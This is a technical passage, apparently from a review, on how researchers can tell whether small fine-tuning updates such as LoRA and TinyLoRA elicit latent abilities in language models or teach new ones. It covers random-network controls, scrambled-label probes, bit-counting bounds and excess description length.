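This avoids dividing by a small and noisy gap. If the untuned score in the example above is 65%, the left side equals 1.0. If we treat the untuned score as exact, the lower 95% confidence limit of the left side is −0.1 with five runs and 0.3 with ten, so ten runs are enough to establish that the update recovered at least 90%, but five are not. A small update that clearly beats full fine-tuning passes, but the experimenter should suspect that full fine-tuning needs more tuning.

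Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that its data support, which at least lets readers apply their own standard. Such a margin only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out. Thinking Machines judged their matches by comparing curves, and they acknowledge that noise limits the precision of the reinforcement-learning results. Their rank-one result would be stronger with a margin fixed in advance.

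### Equal scores, different weights

A fair match in scores doesn't mean that the two methods changed the model in the same way. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights of RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning on six classification tasks, and of LLaMA2-7B after fine-tuning on maths or code. Using singular value decomposition, they compared the directions of each matrix's strongest components after fine-tuning with all the original ones. They call a component y an intruder dimension if

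$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

The x's are the original directions and ε is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so an intruder is a strong component whose direction is not close to any original direction. Models trained with LoRA had many intruders among their ten strongest components per matrix, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. At very high ranks, LoRA's intruders mostly disappeared.

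Shuttleworth and colleagues describe the RoBERTa models as equally accurate, which slightly overstates the match. At rank 8, LoRA was within about a point of full fine-tuning on five tasks, but on WinoGrande, a commonsense test with two possible answers per question, it scored 63.5% to full fine-tuning's 65.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so LoRA achieved 85% of full fine-tuning's gain over chance.

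They then tested what the intruders do by weakening the strongest one in each matrix:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^{\top}$$

The intruder has strength σ and directions u and v, and λ is the share of its strength that remains. The measure of forgetting is the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. The table gives percentage changes relative to the fine-tuned model.

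| Model and task | Rank | Strength kept | Change in accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 70% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 1 | 50% | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 1 | 10% | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |

In RoBERTa, weakening a neighbouring original component increased forgetting instead, so the intruders seem to cause much of the damage. Moderately weakening the intruders lowered accuracy only a little, but nearly removing them from low-rank models lowered it a good deal, so in those models they evidently contribute to the task but are stronger than it requires.

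LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task, but at high learning rates it forgot more. It also lost earlier abilities faster when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession.

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) attributes the difference between the methods to how concentrated their updates are. An intruder appears when an update's strength along one direction exceeds a threshold that depends on the original matrix. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 350 to 385 directions per matrix, and its strongest new direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to cross the threshold. LoRA puts its changes into at most r directions, so it can cross more easily. For a rank-256 Mistral adapter, halving the learning rate cut the share of layers past the threshold from 91% to 27% without hurting its GSM8K score. The number of intruders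 therefore depends partly on the training settings and can differ greatly between two equally accurate adapters.

This undermines the claim that LoRA and full fine-tuning find the same solution, but not the claim that an ability was latent. The sufficiency test needs only a small update that produces the ability and is too small to contain it, even if full fine-tuning produces the ability another way. The difference does matter for conclusions about full fine-tuning, which might have taught the model a new method that scores no better than the existing one the adapter brought out.

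An intruder doesn't necessarily mean that the adapter taught the model a new ability. In a matrix with 768 original directions at right angles, an equal mixture of all of them has a cosine of only 0.036 with each one, so it would count as an intruder even though it consists entirely of old directions. An update along such a direction could switch on an existing ability or add part of a new one, and the cosine doesn't distinguish between the two.

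Two models with equal scores on one benchmark may still differ on other problems that seem to need the same skill, especially if one has forgotten more of what it learned in pretraining. To claim that a general ability was latent, and not just the ability to pass one test, an evaluator should also compare the two methods on problems unlike those used in training.

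## Repeating the test on a randomly initialised network

The test's second premise is that an update this small can't encode the task by itself. Matching full fine-tuning in a fair comparison doesn't establish this, but researchers can check it by repeating the same training on a network with random weights.

### Running the control

1. Build a network with the same architecture and tokeniser as the pretrained model, and draw its weights at random.
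2. Check that nothing trivial holds it back, such as badly scaled normalisation layers or outputs.
3. Freeze it, and train the same restricted method on the same examples.
4. Search again for the learning rate and other settings, with as many attempts as the pretrained model had.
5. Compare both scores with what one could get by ignoring the input, for instance by always giving the most common answer.

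Untrained image classifiers looked almost impossible to reprogram until Englert and Lazić corrected their normalisation statistics, and language models have a similar problem. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a rank-16 adapter to memorise random token sequences on frozen models with 2.2 million parameters. The adapter stored 2.80 bits per trained parameter on a model pretrained on Wikipedia text and 0.71 on an untrained copy. The untrained model did worse because its outputs were so small that no adapter could have raised a token's probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied the outputs, the adapter stored 2.96 bits per parameter on the pretrained model and 3.23 on the untrained one. So pretraining doesn't seem to increase how much arbitrary material an adapter can store.

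Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained only the input and output layers, the normalisation parameters and the position embeddings, about 0.1% of the weights, on seven tasks unrelated to text, including image classification and protein folding. This did about as well as training a whole transformer from scratch, and it matched or beat a frozen transformer with random weights on every task.

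They used one learning rate for nearly everything. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with a search over learning rates, and full training then beat the frozen models on all four. The comparison with random weights changed too:

| Task | Random, fixed rate | GPT-2, fixed rate | Random, tuned rate | GPT-2, tuned rate |
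|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 91.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 61.7% | 68.2% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10, read one pixel at a time | 36.1% | 38.6% | 44.2% | 54.7% |

The advantage of pretraining shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST but grew from 2.5 points to 10.5 on the pixel-by-pixel task. A badly tuned control can therefore lead researchers to overstate or understate the advantage.

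### What each kind of random network rules out

Fresh random weights differ from pretrained ones in many ways, and some of those differences have nothing to do with stored abilities. Other controls keep part of what pretraining produced:

| Control network | What it keeps | What it rules out, if the pretrained model still does better |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | Nothing | The architecture and the update are enough by themselves |
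| Matched statistics | The mean and spread of each layer's weights | Pretraining only gave the weights a convenient scale |
| Shuffled weights | Every value in a layer, in a random position | The distribution of values is enough, whatever their arrangement |
| Redrawn embeddings | All the layers except the token vectors | The task needs no information about particular words |

Lu and colleagues tested random weights with statistics matched to GPT-2's at their fixed learning rate. On a task that requires the model to restore a bit string it saw earlier, accuracy rose from 75.8% with ordinary random weights to 100%, the same as with GPT-2's weights. On MNIST it rose from 91.7% to 97.2%, compared with 98.0% for GPT-2's weights, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 61.7% to 56.5%. The scale of the weights explains much of the benefit of pretraining on the first two tasks, but none of it on CIFAR-10.

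*Transfusion* (2019), a study of transfer to medical images, points out that two sets of weights can have the same mean and spread but quite different distributions. Shuffling the trained weights avoids this problem because it changes only their positions, not their values. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which pretrains language models on abstract generated data, reports that shuffling the weights within each layer removed most of the benefit of pretraining. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) also found that shuffling caused large drops in performance on addition and on a retrieval task.

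Researchers can also copy one property at a time onto random weights. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) did this for 13 models to explain why pretrained and random networks differ in how well an input can be reconstructed from their layers. No single property accounted for the difference across models. A shuffled copy is probably the best default, since it is easy to make and removes most worries about scale.

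### Recalling facts from an untrained BERT

LAMA is a benchmark of factual sentences with a blank to fill, such as "Dante was born in ____". With prompts written by people, BERT fills 31.1% of the blanks correctly. Researchers treated this as a lower bound on the facts BERT stores, and tried to raise it by optimising prompts on other facts of the same kinds. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) reached 48.6% with OptiPrompt, a method that trains a soft prompt for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth.

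The prompts may have done more than help BERT to recall facts, because the training and test facts share patterns, even though none of the training facts appeared in the test. In the continent relation, the right answer is Antarctica 72% of the time. Always giving each relation's most common answer scores 17.3% overall. A simple word-counting classifier scores 24.6%. It can learn that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe and that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

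To see whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimised them on untrained networks. These results use a slightly smaller test set that suits all four models:

| Model | Hand-written prompt | Soft prompt, pretrained | Soft prompt, random | Fine-tuned, pretrained | Fine-tuned, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 30.6% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 51.9% | 19.8% |
| BERT-Large | 32.2% | 52.7% | 19.3% | 54.9% | 19.6% |
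| RoBERTa-Large | 23.6% | 47.8% | 19.6% | 52.3% | 21.4% |
| ALBERT | 27.4% | 44.6% | 16.9% | 52.8% | 21.1% |

An untrained BERT thus gets a fifth of the facts right, nearly always by giving the most common answer. Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would overcorrect, because BERT may also store some of the facts that the untrained network gets right. Zhong and colleagues instead classed a test fact as easy if any of these models could predict it, and as hard otherwise: the word-counting classifier, a BERT fine-tuned from random weights, or a BERT fine-tuned with randomly redrawn embeddings.

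| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined and paraphrased (LPAQA) | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| Optimised tokens (AutoPrompt) | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Optimised vectors (OptiPrompt) | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt improved on hand-written prompts by 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. Much of the gain on easy facts is probably learning. The gain on hard facts is better evidence of recall, although some of those facts may follow patterns that all three models missed.

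AutoPrompt's results show that the control can miss a method's ability to learn from the training facts. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the untrained BERT, but on the pretrained BERT it gained 27 points on easy facts and only 2 on hard ones, and for six relations its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. It evidently can learn from the training facts, but only with a network that responds to its prompts in a usable way. Even a small edit to a prompt can shift BERT towards one answer. Adding "a" to the end of the hand-written prompt "has the position of" made it answer "bishop" 51% of the time instead of 10%.

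Soft prompts steer the control network slightly better when only its embeddings are redrawn. Averaged across relations, they scored about 17% with all weights random and 20% with redrawn embeddings.

### Algorithms in a random transformer

An untrained network can't store facts about Dante, but it may be able to do arithmetic. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze two-layer transformers at their random weights and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output layer.

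| Task | Random, 1,024 wide | Random, 16 wide | Fully trained, 16 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker earlier in the text | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Judging whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The parenthesis task has only four tokens, and accuracy stayed at 100% when the position vectors were frozen too, so training about 8,200 numbers was enough. On modular addition, when only the output layer was trained, the network memorised 48% of the training sums but got 0.4% of the unseen test sums right, so training the input embeddings mattered for generalising. In theory a soft prompt could replace trained embeddings, since Hsu and Lai extend their approximation result to transformers whose embedding and output layers are also random.

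Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network does many things in different low-dimensional parts of its activation space, and training the embeddings steers the computation into a part that happens to do what the task needs. In the modular addition network, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 64% of the variation after the first layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained network. When they trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers, errors rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32.

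Random transformers did poorly on tasks that need many dimensions. A random transformer memorised 4.5% of 262,144 arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. A random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters predicted the text of simple children's stories roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million.

The paper concludes that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before training. This seems to overstate what the random layers contribute. For modular addition, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in circles, which is already part of the solution.

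The random network will often pass the test for simple algorithms, which makes the test uninformative. A pretrained model may well store a procedure for addition, but a score of 100% isn't evidence of this if a random network gets the same score. One remedy is to shrink the update until the random network fails. Another is to compare training speed. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the random and pretrained networks both learned to combine two bit strings perfectly, but the random one took about 40 times as many steps. Both networks used the same learning rate, so the random one might have learned faster with better tuning.

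### Scrambled labels

A companion control keeps the pretrained network and replaces the task with an arbitrary one that pretraining can't have taught. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced it for probes trained on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can still do well on new sentences, but only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

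*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) measures a ratio instead, the share of the control task's error that disappears on the real task. It also repeats the scrambling ten times and averages the results. The last column applies that ratio to Hewitt and Liang's figures:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 90% |
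| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 63% |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 | 86% |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real task. The probe with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved most of its 97.3% accuracy by memorisation, so that score is weak evidence about ELMo. The probe may not have memorised, though, and ELMo may still contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

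The same control works for adapters and prompts. Li and colleagues' experiment with randomly labelled digits was an early version, though it could measure only training accuracy, because each image had its own random label. It helps to scramble the labels so that the suspected shortcut survives. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will help a model when inserted into another run. Hidden states from early positions help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives each position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For LAMA, one could shuffle the answers within each relation, which would preserve how often each answer appears but break the link between each subject and its answer.

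### What beating a random network leaves open

Using both controls together reveals a problem with the first. *Probing via Prompting*, whose trained prefixes hardly worked on an untrained GPT-2, also tried random tags:

| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Most common tag (real / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 94.3% | 74.5% | 12.6% / 6.6% |
| Random GPT-2 | 13.1% | 7.7% | 12.6% / 6.6% |

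On the real tags, the pretrained network easily beats the random one, as one would hope. But it also wins easily on the random tags, by 74.5% to 7.7%. An experimenter who relied on this control would conclude that GPT-2 already had the random tagging scheme stored in its weights, which is impossible because the researchers made the scheme up. *Probing via Prompting* treats the result as a criticism of control tasks, since it shows that their scores depend on the network as well as the probe. The result is at least as damaging to the random-initialisation control, because GPT-2 can beat a random network by representing words in a way that makes new labels easy to attach.

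Much smaller updates can do something similar. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one constant vector per layer and matched a rank-8 LoRA across 17 tasks and 18 models. The vectors averaged 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the untuned models. They argue that the models already held the expertise. But the vectors also did as well as LoRA on a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary rules. They say that in these cases the model provides the ability to use a table and training adds the table. Training therefore taught the models something new, even though the models already had most of what the tasks required.

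Beating a random network therefore shows that pretraining helped, but not that it supplied this particular ability. Pretraining also supplies general features that make many new tasks easier to learn. The second premise is about the chance of success in a model that has those features but lacks the ability, so a model pretrained without the task is a better control than a random network.

Lu and colleagues provide a rough example. On CIFAR-10, their frozen random transformer scored 61.7%, GPT-2 scored 68.2%, and a transformer pretrained on labelled photographs scored 72.5%. Pretraining on photographs therefore added 10.8 points over the random network. But GPT-2, which was trained only on text, gained 6.5 points, so about 60% of the apparent benefit didn't depend on training on photographs. The fixed learning rate and small differences in architecture make the exact share doubtful.

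Ideally, one would pretrain two models on the same corpus, with the task's material removed from one of them, and then give both the same small update. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, and it's hard to know what to remove. Deleting every arithmetic problem, for example, would still leave recipes, receipts and football scores, which also involve arithmetic.

Two substitutes require less compute. An evaluator can use an earlier checkpoint from the same pretraining run, saved before the ability appeared, or train the finished model on an invented task of the same form, such as a cipher. Both probably underestimate what a small update can teach, because the early checkpoint also has poorer general features, and an invented task is often harder to learn than a real one because its rules are arbitrary. If the update succeeds on either, the second premise is doubtful. If it fails on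 both, the evidence for latency is stronger than a failure on a random network would provide, but an update might still teach a real task with simpler rules than the invented one.

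## Counting the information in an update

Training a random network tests whether a small update could be enough for a task on its own. Another check is to compare estimates of how much information the update can hold and how much the task requires. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice with equally likely answers.

### Why parameters are the wrong unit

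Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, so they can turn a frozen model into at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, or about 4 × 10⁶². Even that many models can match every possible answer key for at most 208 yes-or-no questions, because n questions have 2ⁿ possible keys. On a random key to 7,500 questions, about the number of training problems in GSM8K, the best of these models would get only about 60% right.

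A 208-bit update could store about 200 random yes-or-no labels. Testing on new questions can rule out memorized answers, but the update could still have stored a rule, since many useful rules fit in 208 bits. Success is therefore weak evidence that the capability was already latent, unless the task takes far more than 208 bits to specify.

The number of parameters also doesn't determine the number of bits. At 32-bit precision, the same thirteen parameters could hold up to 416 bits. Choosing which weights to train can add more information than their values do, since identifying one weight among seven billion takes about 33 bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of the gap by training 10 to 100 weights, but it chose them at random, so the choice contained no information about the task.

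An update also can't contain more information than the training script, random seed and dataset together, because anyone with those and the pretrained model can rebuild the fine-tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this point against earlier work that compressed fine-tuning updates to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, that would be about 3 billion bits, but their GSM8K training data takes up only 30 million. Even full fine-tuning can therefore add little information when the dataset is small.

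A parameter can store only a limited amount of information. Using random tokens, Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning and somewhat less for a rank-16 adapter. They cite earlier estimates of 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge and 3.6 for random tokens. Their measurements were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter's capacity grows with its rank, though lower ranks can store more per parameter.

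At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the rank-one adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama would hold 6 to 12 million bits, instead of the nominal 48 million. A thirteen-parameter update would hold 26 to 52 bits, but applying the same rate to such a small update is a guess, so the nominal 208 bits is the safer upper limit.

### What a reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, the limit may come from the rewards. Thinking Machines derive it for policy-gradient training, in which a model writes an answer τ, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights θ along

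$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here π_θ(τ) is the probability that the model gave its answer, and A, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward for answers to the same problem. The gradient term depends only on the model and the text it wrote. Any news about which answers are right has to come through the single number A, which gives

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

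R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, and I measures how much the update reveals about it. H is the entropy of the advantage, or its average information in bits, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. With a right-or-wrong reward, each answer supplies at most about one bit, regardless of the answer's length or the model's size. Predictable outcomes supply less: a model that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.47 bits per answer, and one that never succeeds gets none.

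The 320,000 bits in the MATH experiment come from 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. The rank-one adapter's 3 million parameters could store all of these bits, and full fine-tuning received no more information, so the two methods should perform equally well, judging by the training signal alone. Thinking Machines extend this prediction to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose training used 5.3 million answers, and expect that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

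A stronger argument would be that 320,000 bits are too few to encode the skill, so most of it must have been in the model already. Unlike the match between the two methods, this would be evidence of latency, but it requires an estimate of how many bits the skill takes. Thinking Machines estimated that ordinary training text contains about one bit per token once a language model has compressed it. At that rate, 320,000 bits could specify 320,000 tokens, the length of a long textbook. That is far too little to teach a randomly initialized network English and mathematics, but a model that can already read might learn a good deal from a textbook.

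The argument is much stronger for the thirteen-parameter adapter. One pass through GSM8K with four answers per problem supplies up to 30,000 bits of reward, so the tighter limit is the adapter's storage of 208 bits. That could specify only a paragraph of text, which is enough to instruct a model to write out its working and check it, but hardly enough to teach it arithmetic.

Thinking Machines say the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients, because other methods, such as training a model to predict its environment, might extract much more from each episode. The limit also covers only information about the reward, so the 320,000 bits don't include the wording of the problems, which also shapes the update.

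### Adapters smaller than a kilobyte

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026) counts the bits in small adapters more exactly. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using a separate rank-64 LoRA for each. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to match each LoRA model's token probabilities on answers the TinyLoRA model wrote. Each TinyLoRA adapter had 3,984 trained numbers, 16 for each of 249 matrices.

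At 16 bits per number, an adapter would take up 63,744 bits. The researchers rounded every number to one of five shared values, then encoded them so that more common values took fewer bits. This reduced the total to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, or 0.9 to 2.0 bits per number. In programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the numbers rounded to the same near-zero value. The tiny adapters kept 84% to 97% of the rank-64 adapters' accuracy, though these percentages measure the share of accuracy kept, not the share of the gap recovered.

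The count leaves out everything fixed in advance, including the pretrained weights, the positions of the adapters and the random matrices that TinyLoRA uses. The researchers added four bits for choosing among ten numbers of rounding levels, because they made that choice after seeing the results. By this standard, the task-specific subspaces of Zhang, Liu and Shao would require a very large number of bits, because the count would have to include their directions.

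The bit count leads to a guarantee about new problems. For right-or-wrong answers, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

C is the size of the adapter in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. The bound develops the idea behind the intrinsic-dimension bound of Aghajanyan and colleagues, but it counts bits instead of dimensions and has no unspecified constant. For mathematics, C was 7,726, m was 456,285 and n was 64. With δ at 5%, the last term is 8.6 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems adds another 2.2 points. An adapter made of 3 million 16-bit numbers would give a penalty of nearly 680 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

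The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's scores. The paper concludes that training gave the model new capabilities that generalise. The bound supports the claim that they generalise, but it gives no evidence that they were new, because the penalty for a 7,726-bit update is the same whether it activates an existing skill or adds a new one. Some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format, since the database task, for instance, required answers inside particular tags.

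Whether the adapters are evidence that a capability was already latent depends on how much information the tasks need. Fewer than 8,000 bits produced most of the improvement. That seems too little to teach a model to program, but it could easily teach conventions or a few useful habits.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a formal definition of how much information a task needs. Let T be a task, δ a target score, and θ the weights of a model. Task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target, either alone or with access to the model:

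$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}$$

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks have a high C(T) but a low C(T | θ). The sufficiency test requires both conditions. Sorting texts by a keyword, for example, has a low C(T), so we learn almost nothing about a model from a short program that makes it do this.

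No algorithm can calculate the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. Their programs contained a prompt, training examples for fine-tuning the model, or a trained adapter. They counted the Python script but not the standard libraries it called. They counted 16 bits for each adapter weight, or fewer with a method that learned how precisely to store it. They compressed prompts and examples using the model itself, so text that the model predicts well adds few bits. This is appropriate because such text gives the model little new information.

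The untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. The script takes up 2,832 to 3,704 of those bits, depending on whether the program trains on its examples or puts them in a prompt. The text of the examples therefore took up only about 650 to 1,500 bits. A program of 1.2 million bits reached 78.4%, and the largest programs did little better. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised OLMo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

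Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, stored examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. An ordinary adapter evidently uses more bits than necessary to record what training supplied. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test TinyLoRA, which would probably do much better on this measure.

They also compared random, pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models, where post-training is the developers' own fine-tuning after pretraining. With OLMo3-7B, the best GSM8K score from any program rose from 1.1% for random weights to 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys rules such as "do not use commas", it rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. Gibberish can obey some of those rules, so even a random model can score well above zero.

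The 1.1% is a useful control because it shows that training from a random start on the 395,000 GSM8K-style examples couldn't find weights that score 67.6%, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. It doesn't show that no program of the same length could do better. The longest programs stored a full set of weights, about 110 billion bits, and a program that long could contain the pretrained weights along with the changes that took them to 67.6%. As with any random control, the result also doesn't show that pretraining supplied grade-school maths as such.

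Post-training raised the best scores further and made the programs much shorter. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved its scores. A short program shows that an ability is easy to reach now but doesn't show when the model acquired it, so these results don't establish that post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach. The post-training data included material for both GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge, and its 45 billion tokens were enough to teach the model new abilities.

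All these lengths are conservative estimates of C(T | θ). They are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. A more serious problem is that nobody has measured C(T) for any of these tasks. Solving word problems in English presumably takes far more than 4,358 bits, but without a figure for C(T) we can't calculate how much of the information was in the model.

### Excess description length

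Donoway and colleagues estimate the information from the training run instead, which avoids the search for short programs. Suppose two people have identical models and the same questions, but only one has the answers. She sends him the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress them, and after each answer they both train their models on it in the same way. An answer to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is also the model's loss on that answer. The total cost is the description length of the answers:

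$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it. Some of that cost remains even for the finished model θ*, whose average loss on new examples is L_test. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts it:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

On a graph, EDL is the area between the loss curve on the first pass through the data and the final test loss. It estimates how much generalisable information the model learned from the data. Each invented example below uses eight four-choice questions, so an uninformed guess has a loss of 2 bits per question.

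| Case | Cost of each answer in bits | MDL | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 2.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Teaching | 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Elicitation, learning rate too low | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 10.4 | 0.2 | 8.8 |

In the elicitation case, the model absorbs 2.6 bits and its loss falls by 1.8 bits per question. In the teaching case, it absorbs more information and improves less. The model in the last row starts from the same point as the one in the first and, after further passes over the data, reaches the same final quality. Its EDL is more than three times as high because it learned slowly at first. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm. An evaluator comparing two tasks needs to tune the training for both. Otherwise, a badly chosen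 learning rate can make an elicited ability look taught.

### Toy models of learning

Random labels give an EDL of about zero. If the answers to four-choice questions are random, each takes 2 bits to encode during training, and each new one still takes 2 bits afterwards, even if the model has memorised the whole training set. EDL therefore measures something different from the storage experiments, which count memorised random tokens. EDL can be negative when overfitting makes the model worse on new examples than it was during training.

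The toy task made up of separate concepts gives a different curve. If there are K concepts, and seeing one example of a concept saves Δ bits on every later example of it, then after n random examples,

$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 concepts and a saving of one bit each, this gives:

| Examples | Concepts seen | EDL | EDL per example |
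|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39% | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 83% | 53.4 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99% | 96.0 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 100.0 | 0.10 |

Early examples contribute little because the model can't yet apply what it has learned to most of the test. EDL per example peaks at about 1,790 examples and then falls, as new examples increasingly repeat known concepts.

Rare skills have little effect on EDL. A rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of questions improves the average loss by only 0.03 bits. An evaluator interested in one dangerous step of a long procedure could miss it if the test set also covers everything else, so it would be better to measure EDL on that step alone.

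Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall at first, as the model quickly learns the answer format, and then to rise as it learns the task. In their appendix, however, they calculate that it rises from the start, assuming that both losses fall steadily. An early dip is therefore not a reliable sign of format learning. Their practical advice, to score only the answer tokens or teach the format beforehand, applies either way.

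Their claim that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits by ruling out rival hypotheses needs qualification. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, only one of which answers "yes" to a question. A "yes" provides 10 bits, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so the label provides about 0.01 bits on average. No yes-or-no label can average more than one bit. Longer answers can provide much more, so a single worked example may be enough to select a skill.

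### The patterns for elicitation and teaching

From these models, Donoway and colleagues predict that EDL per example will fall steadily with more data when training elicits an ability, but rise at first when it teaches one. They also expect total EDL to be small relative to the improvement when training elicits an ability, and large when it teaches one. They report that both patterns held for arithmetic and reasoning tasks in Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

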